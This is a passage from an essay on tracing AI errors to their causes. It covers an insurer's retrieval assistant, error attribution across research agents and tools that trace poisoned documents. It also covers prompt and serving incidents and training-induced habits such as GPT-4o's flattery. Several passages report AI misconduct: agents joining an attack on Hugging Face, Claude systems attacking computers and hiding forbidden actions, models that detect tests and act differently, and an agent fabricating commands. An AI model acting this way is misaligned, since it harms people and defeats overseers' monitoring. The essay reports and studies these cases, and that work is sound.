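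The answer was wrong because a document was missing from the context. No citation could have revealed this, because a citation can only point to something the model received. The citation of passage 2 was faithful, since the passage supported "60 days" and led the model to produce it. Deleting or altering the passages in the context wouldn't have revealed the missing document either.

The insurer was lucky that the search had at least ranked the current policy. If the policy had been missing from the store, the trace would not have shown it, and the investigator would have had to compare the store with an outside list, such as the legal department's register of policies in force.

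### Trying out the repairs

The insurer can test possible repairs on copies of the store and the index before it changes the live system. Suppose it runs the customer's question 40 times with each repair (the results are invented):

| Repair | "90 days" | "60 days" | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| Send four passages instead of three | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Delete the 2023 policy | 39 | 0 | 1 |
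| Search only the policy that applies to this claim | 39 | 0 | 1 |

Sending a fourth passage puts both policies in the context, but nothing in either passage shows which one applies, so the assistant is about equally likely to use either. Deleting the old policy moves the current one up to third place, and the assistant gets this question right. However, some customers' claims still fall under the 2023 policy, and the assistant would now tell those customers that they have 90 days when they have 60.

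The last repair avoids this. Once each passage is labeled with the dates when it applies, the search can leave out any policy that doesn't apply to the customer's claim. This repair could cause the search to choose the wrong policy for customers under either one, so the test questions have to include customers under both.

The insurer can also search its stored traces for the old passage's content hash to find other customers who may have received the wrong deadline. Most of them have probably not complained.

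### Comparing versions

If a system used to work, looking for what changed can be faster. If 16 changes went live between the last good answer and the first bad one, the investigator can test the version with only the first eight, keep halving the remaining candidates, and find the cause in four tests. This works if a single change is responsible. If two changes cause the error only together, halving can separate them and fail to find the cause.

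Comparing versions would have misled the insurer. The wrong answers began the day the new policy came into force, but the model and the instructions were the same as the day before. With an older index, which held only the 2023 policy, the assistant would still have answered "60 days". Its answer had stayed the same while the correct answer changed, so restoring an earlier version would not have fixed the error.

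### Why training data comes last

The claims sorter retrieves no documents, so the investigator first checks its input, threshold and version. Suppose the trace shows that the sorter received the day of filing but not the policy that applied. A claim filed on day 74 under the old policy could then have the same input as one filed on day 74 under the new policy. Two of the similar past claims had wrong labels, which suggests a problem in the training data, but correcting those labels would not enable the sorter to tell the two day-74 claims apart.

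The insurer has to add the policy to the sorter's inputs and retrain it or, better, have an ordinary program calculate the deadline from the policy and the dates, which needs no training.

Reading the sorter's input takes minutes. Computing influence scores takes longer and gives less certain results, and retraining the sorter can change its output for claims it already handled correctly.

### Errors that pass through several agents

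Deep research agents are harder to debug because they often consist of several agents that pass text to one another. Typically, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A fact or citation can go wrong at any handover, and the finished report doesn't show where the error happened.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, locate such errors by comparing each agent's output only with what that agent received. The check assumes that the inputs are correct, whatever earlier agents did to them. For each sentence an agent wrote, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) copies out every stretch of the input that supports it. The check then looks for four kinds of error in turn:

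- Hallucination: the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- Uncited output: cited input supports the sentence, but the agent left the citation out.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but they omit a source that it needs.

To trace an error in the final report, a program first checks the orchestrator for a mistake. If it finds none, it checks the agent that wrote the supporting text, and continues backward in this way until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

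In one case, a search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data through joint databases. None of the pages the tool had retrieved contained this claim. The researcher agent repeated it with the summary's links, and the orchestrator put it in the report with links to the same articles. Both agents passed the check because each had followed its input. A reader who opened the links would have found real articles without the claim, but could not have known that the mistake came from the search tool's summary, two steps earlier.

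An orchestrator can also make fabricated information harder to spot. When a researcher agent made up a set of commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, the orchestrator summarised them in vaguer terms and kept the link to the official manual. The summary looks more plausible than the commands, which a programmer could have tested by running them.

Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source systems on 20 research questions. These are the results for AI-Q, a system from Nvidia:

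| Agent | Sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in the final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Search tool's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but far fewer of the errors in the final reports were traced to it. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the program works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the program attributes the error to the orchestrator and does not record the invention. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made a mistake, and a perfect orchestrator would not necessarily remove all of them.

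About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In the second system, MS-Agent, the errors were split almost evenly between the orchestrator and the agent that drafted the report. In the third, TrajectoryKit, all the errors came from the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit used one small model for every agent, while the other two gave the orchestrator a much stronger one. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model matters more than the system's design, but they did not test this by running one system with different models.

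The most reliable texts came from a single document. AI-Q's search snippets, which are excerpts from one page, had mistakes in 3.8% of cases, against 62.0% for summaries of several pages at once. This suggested a repair, which was to give the orchestrator the snippets in place of the researcher's notes. A second repair added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, the two changes had these effects:

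| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both repairs raised recall by about five percentage points without lowering the quality of the reports. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so confirming the gain would require a larger test.

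For 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, the check gave the same label that human annotators had agreed on. It also picked out the same supporting text as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences. This is accurate enough for a developer to decide which agent to work on first, because that decision rests on hundreds of sentences. It is weaker evidence about a single disputed sentence, especially if the search has to go back through two or three agents and find the right text each time.

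### Planted documents

The insurer's error came from an old policy left in the store through neglect. Someone may also plant a wrong document there deliberately to make the system give a particular false answer, which security researchers call poisoning.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) was the first work on tracing a wrong answer back to the planted texts that caused it. The operator gives users a button for reporting a wrong answer. The report and the user's question go to a system called RAGForensics, which searches the document store for the texts responsible and asks a language model to judge them.

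RAGForensics can start only after someone has noticed the error. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that requires neither an error report nor knowledge of the false answer. It searches the retrieved documents for the words that would become the planted answer. In the paper's own comparison, TRACE detected planted documents better than RAGForensics and took less time per question, so an operator might be able to run it on answers before users see them.

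RAGCharacter, the tool in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), starts from a logged question and answer, finds the passage responsible, and then looks for the short stretches of characters within it that best explain the answer. If someone has altered one sentence in a long manual, the operator can correct that sentence and keep the rest. The tool also works with closed models. Masking or removing text is a separate, later step, so the investigator has time to save the evidence first.

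According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), tools that trace errors to whole documents score each document on how high it ranked, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much the output depends on it. The insurer's superseded policy would score highly on all three. Such a tool can identify the document that produced a wrong answer, but it can't show whether anyone intended that result. To find that out, the operator needs the store's records of who added the file, when, and from where.

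### Changed instructions

When a developer changes a model's standing instructions, a trace of the full context contains the new wording. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide". In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

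The instruction was visible in the full context of an affected reply, but users had no access to that context. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders can compare versions. However, a prompt doesn't record who edited it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process, which an investigator can establish only from records of access and approval.

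An instruction that makes outputs worse may also look harmless. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of testing had found no problem. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each on a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

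An investigator cannot detect an effect of this size from a single run. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 87%, the investigator needs about 1,800 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. The insurer's 40 replays were enough only because the error occurred nearly every time.

The instruction was one of three causes behind the complaints. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. A trace that includes the settings would show this change at once. Later that month, engineers tried to clear the model's old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, so that it would resume faster. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful and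 repeated itself.

Claude Code's requests included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to discard the older reasoning, so even a copy of the context made just before each request was sent could have looked complete.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's own staff, and finding its cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code changes and the surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

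### Faults in the servers

A serving fault can cause a wrong output even when the inputs are fine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai characters. The third, a bug in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chip, could make the system drop the most probable token.

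The stored prompt, documents and settings would have looked the same for a good answer and a bad one. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know which server handled the request, and its chip type and software version. Replaying the request might not reproduce the fault either. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, so 40 independent replays would have had only about a 28% chance of hitting it at least once. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

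Anthropic found the faults partly through users' descriptions of what had changed. Its usual tests had missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the faulty outputs. One fault grew worse after a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers, which raised the share of misrouted requests to 16% in the worst hour. At first, nobody connected this change with the complaints.

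### Changes in training

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nothing in a typical user's question would have explained why the answer mentioned goblins.

The first clue came from sorting stored responses by the personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as the others did. Its prompt asked for playful language, but that could not explain why goblins were also becoming more common in responses to users who had never selected it.

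The investigators then examined training by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. During training, mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread to outputs produced without it. The investigators searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 last, and found many goblins there. Earlier models had probably written some of these examples, which would have reinforced the habit.

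OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company therefore added an instruction in its programming tool to suppress mentions of goblins. A trace from that tool contains the instruction but not the training that made it necessary.

An earlier case shows that a company may learn less when it has to act quickly. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI adjusted the prompt within days, then restored the previous version. The rollback confirmed that the update was at fault, but not which of its several changes was responsible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives only an "early assessment" that changes which looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have caused the problem together. OpenAI's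 standard tests and a trial with users had both looked good, and the only warning came from expert testers who felt the model was slightly off.

### A bad source, and a dispute about the cause

The closest public parallel to the insurer's case comes from Amazon, whose shopping site had several outages within a week in early 2026. In one of them, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement doesn't include a trace of the tool's run, which could have shown whether the outdated page was in the tool's context, or a substitution test, which could have shown whether that page produced the advice.

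Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems should not have let one engineer's mistake spread so far. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a different account by the Financial Times, which saw two versions of an internal document about the outages. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon maintains that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

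Records could settle part of this disagreement, such as how many incidents involved AI tools. The rest is about which of several contributing factors should be called the cause. Updating the wiki, having the tool check the age of its sources, or limiting how far one engineer's change can spread might each have prevented the outage. A different team is responsible for each, and a company has reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

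Records also show what a system did more reliably than why it did it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established from messages and transcripts that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but said only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how a test was scored. The investigators' data missed a small part of the activity, and the volume was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

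## Whether partial explanations are enough

The insurer found the faults in both of its systems without anyone reading a single weight. The case for practical explanation generalises from investigations like this one:

1. People who have to repair a system, contest an output or decide whether to rely on it need to know which inputs made the difference, not the whole mechanism.
2. Tracing identifies those inputs.
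3. The people concerned can act well on what they learn.

If all three premises are true, tracing is enough for these purposes. The argument doesn't cover other purposes, such as developing a science of how networks compute.

The third premise has the weakest evidence. Readers seldom open citations, showing confidence scores has rarely made people's decisions more accurate, and experiments with training examples have had mixed results. An investigator who can replay the run has an advantage over those readers because they can test a suspicion instead of just looking at a display.

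### What an explanation has to contain

The first premise fits an account of causation by the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One thing causes another if someone could change the second by changing the first and nothing else that matters. In notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X causes Y if, for some values a and b,

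P(Y | do(X = a)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = b))

Here "do" means that someone sets X from outside instead of just observing it. The investigator did this in the insurer's substitution test by changing the deadline in passage 2 to 75 days, and nearly all the answers changed to match. The number in the passage therefore caused the number in the answer, whatever happened in between.

The condition "nothing else that matters" is hard to meet. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, deleting the sentence about Charlie did not meet it, because the deletion also made "He" refer to John.

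Woodward also treats explanation as a matter of degree. A deeper explanation answers more what-if questions, and a causal claim holds only over some range of changes. The assistant follows passage 2 when its deadline changes to 75 days, but might not if it changed to 6,000 days. Abbas and colleagues' models fell back on memory more often when the edits were larger. A full account of the mechanism would show where that range ends, but the insurer can repair its search without knowing this.

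Research on how people explain things to one another also supports the premise. Miller (2019) reviewed that research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they pick out one or two causes, often the unusual ones. The customer wants to know why the assistant answered 60 days instead of 90, and "it was given the old policy" is a good reply. Miller also found that causes make better explanations than probabilities, so a customer is unlikely to accept a confidence score of 0.93 as a reason. But Miller describes people's choice of causes as biased, and an explanation that satisfies the customer may omit the cause that matters most for the repair.

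*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Páez, 2019) supports only part of the premise. Páez agrees that an explanation should give its particular audience understanding, and that it may simplify the truth to do so. But he argues that people can't understand a single decision without some grasp of the model as a whole, which they can get from a simpler model that approximates it. The insurer's case partly supports his argument. "Passage 2 produced the answer" is useful only to someone who knows that the system searches a store and forwards the best three passages. But that knowledge is about the system around the model, and it didn't require an approximation of the weights.

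The premise also does not include what the right answer was. The substitution test shows that the old policy determined the answer, but someone still had to know that the policy was out of date.

Two of the three purposes in the premise, repairing a fault and contesting a decision, concern an output that already exists. The third, deciding whether to rely on a system, depends partly on predicting its future outputs, and a trace of one run is poor evidence for that.

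### Readable models, proven accuracy and false reassurance

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. She argues that a simpler model built to explain a complex one must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. She would therefore use a readable model in place of the claims sorter rather than try to explain it.

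One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

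Rudin is right about the sorter, since a short program can count the days to check whether a claim is late. But the argument that readable models lose no accuracy is most convincing for data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Nobody has a readable list of rules that can answer customers' questions about a policy in plain language.

The objection to explaining one model with another applies to ContextCite, which fits a linear model to a language model's behaviour, but not to deletion and substitution tests, which run the deployed model itself. Rudin also objects, more broadly, that showing which parts of an input a model used doesn't show how it used them. In one of her illustrations, the heat map of the evidence that a photo shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the heat map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

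In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questions the demand for explanations. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. When people know little about the causes, he argues, proof that something works can matter more than an account of how it works. By that reasoning, an insurer that had shown its sorter to be 97% accurate for every group of customers might see no need to trace individual labels.

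However, accuracy on past cases can hide a dangerous fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true of the data because hospitals had put asthma patients straight into intensive care, but a hospital that used the rule to send patients home would have endangered them. The researchers decided against using the project's most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody had noticed.

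Another accuracy test on the same records would not have exposed the problem. Tracing might also have missed it, because the nearest training examples to a new asthma patient would have been asthma patients who survived, all correctly labelled. Only a note of their treatment would have revealed the pattern. A trial of the model in real use could have exposed the fault, but it would have put patients at risk.

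London's standard also does little to help someone who has already received a wrong decision. A customer among the 3% can't contest a label by citing the sorter's average accuracy.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think that explanations of single medical decisions are unnecessary and misleading. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* gives the example of a heat map laid over a chest X-ray that a model has classified as pneumonia. The bright area may contain a cloudy patch of lung, part of the heart's outline and traces of how the X-ray machine took the image. The map doesn't show which of these the model used, and doctors tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating models thoroughly instead and reserving explanation methods for developers and auditors who examine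 a model over many cases.

Similar training examples have the same limitation, because the nearest past claim shows that the sorter treats two claims alike but not which features make it do so. Substitution leaves less unexplained. If an investigator changes only the number in a passage and the output changes, the number mattered. The insurer could reasonably follow Ghassemi and colleagues by giving similar examples and influence scores to its investigators, but not to staff who need a quick reason to accept or reject a label.

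### Situations nobody has tested

A replay shows how a system behaves on the inputs someone tried, but many interpretability researchers want to know how it behaves on the others. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering language models would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) goes back to that passage for the original reasons to study mechanisms, one of which is that these models can behave in new ways in situations outside their training.

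Tracing is hardest when a model can detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, even many good replays reveal little about how it behaves in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised its safety tests as tests, so Anthropic's researchers adjusted the activations that represented this recognition and checked whether the model still behaved well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, cites this as a case where a simple method worked and the search for near-complete understanding did not help.

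The objection is sound in principle, but nobody can yet supply the knowledge it requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that nobody knows precisely why a generative model picks one word over another, or why a usually accurate model sometimes makes mistakes. Later that year, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, and would measure its progress by experiment.

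Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason, Lindsey says, is the growing need for forensic investigations after Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

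One of the newer tools translates a model's activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers check important findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt.

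Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Monitors based on such translations now run in Anthropic's products, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

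Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to make sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this holds generally, the first step of reverse-engineering is much easier than most of the field believed. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to models whose architecture is secret. Understanding individual neurons also doesn't yet explain what billions of them compute together.

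The interpretability teams have themselves moved towards partial explanations, which supports the case for tracing. The case is weaker, though, if Anthropic's team is right to be concerned that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less about what the models are doing, which was part of its reason for the move. When a model acts on a belief it never writes down, an investigator may not know which input to change. A translated activation can suggest that the model took the task for a test. The investigator can then remove the signs of a test from the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

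### Causes that resist tracing

The second premise, that tracing identifies the inputs that made the difference, fails in its simple form when either of two causes would have been enough. The insurer could identify two copies of the old policy as the cause by deleting both. The consequences can be worse for a customer whose claim is both late and missing a form, if either fault alone would lead the insurer's system to reject it. Changing only the date or adding only the form would not change the decision, so a search that makes one change at a time finds no cause.

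Woodward's account allows for this by testing each cause with the other absent. Once the form is supplied, the date makes a difference to the decision, and the same is true of the form once the date is corrected. The insurer should therefore give both reasons. If it gives only the date, the customer may successfully dispute it and then be rejected again because of the form.

It is harder to trace an output to a missing input. The assistant answered "60 days" partly because the current policy was missing from its context, but millions of other documents were missing too. Philosophers discuss the same problem using the example of a plant that dies because the gardener didn't water it. Nobody else watered it either, and the gardener is to blame only because watering it was the gardener's job. Likewise, the current policy stands out among the missing documents because the system was supposed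 to supply it. A trace can't establish what the system was supposed to supply, so someone has to get that information from another source, as the investigator does with a register of policies in force.

A list of the ten most influential training examples is almost useless for explaining a behaviour shaped by millions of them. Suppose a million examples contribute equally to a habit and together raise its log-odds by 2. Deleting a thousand of them lowers the log-odds by 0.002, so a habit that appeared in 50% of answers would appear in about 49.95%. Even if retraining caused no other changes, an investigator would need some 16 million runs each of the original and retrained models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

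Sometimes a larger unit gives a better explanation. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's references to goblins to a reward that favoured certain words, which a developer can remove. There may be no such unit for a general ability, such as reading a deadline from a policy. No group of documents taught the assistant to do this, and someone who asks why it usually succeeds needs either measurements of its reliability, as London suggests, or an account of the mechanism.

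### The legal right to an explanation

*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a dispute over a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract that led to a major European ruling on explaining automated decisions. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too poor. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

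On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case, C-203/22, that the company must explain to the customer "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough to show which personal data it used to reach the result and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step of the computation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is very close to a substitution test. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

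The ruling fits the first premise well, because a complete printout of the model's mechanism would fail the Court's test if the customer couldn't understand it. The word "actually" also seems to exclude a plausible explanation that misdescribes how the system reached its result.

The EU AI Act adds a second right. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, notes that the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

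Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same date for the Act becoming generally applicable. July's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

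It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. A bank could also argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its present credit model, because the Act exempts systems already on the market. An applicant could reply that the legislators rewrote the timetable in detail and chose not to postpone this right.

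Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The GDPR right is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions people make based on a system's output. The line between these two kinds of decision is not sharp, because the Court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that an automated credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

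The assistant's "60 days" was information, not a decision about the customer, so neither right clearly covers it. The label "late" may be covered if it led the insurer to reject the claim. Annex III probably doesn't cover the sorter, so the GDPR is the customer's better route. The table compares what the insurer could send with the wording of the two rights. Its last row uses an invented replay with different filing dates.

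| What the customer receives | C-203/22: which personal data, and how the system used them | Article 86: the system's role and the decision's main elements |
|---|---|---|
| The policy passage | No, it contains none of the customer's data | In part, if the passage contributed to the decision |
| "Late, confidence 0.93" | No, this is the result that needs explaining | In part, if the insurer adds the threshold and says whether anyone reviewed the label |
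| The most similar past claim | No, it doesn't show which data mattered | No |
| "You filed on day 74. Up to day 60, the label would have been 'on time'." | Probably | In part, since it gives a main element but not the system's role |

The last of these would help the customer most, because anyone whose policy allows 90 days can see that the sorter used the wrong limit. To satisfy Article 86, the insurer would also have to explain what happened between the label and the rejection. It can get this from its trace if it kept one.

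BEUC wants more from an explanation than this, arguing that people should be able to recognise a violation of their rights, including discrimination, and complain to an authority. An explanation of one person's result is seldom enough for that. Suppose the sorter marks postal claims as late too often, and most of the customers who file by post are elderly. Each elderly customer could receive a true account of how the date on their claim led to the label without learning that others had the same problem. Only someone with access to the results for many customers could find the pattern.
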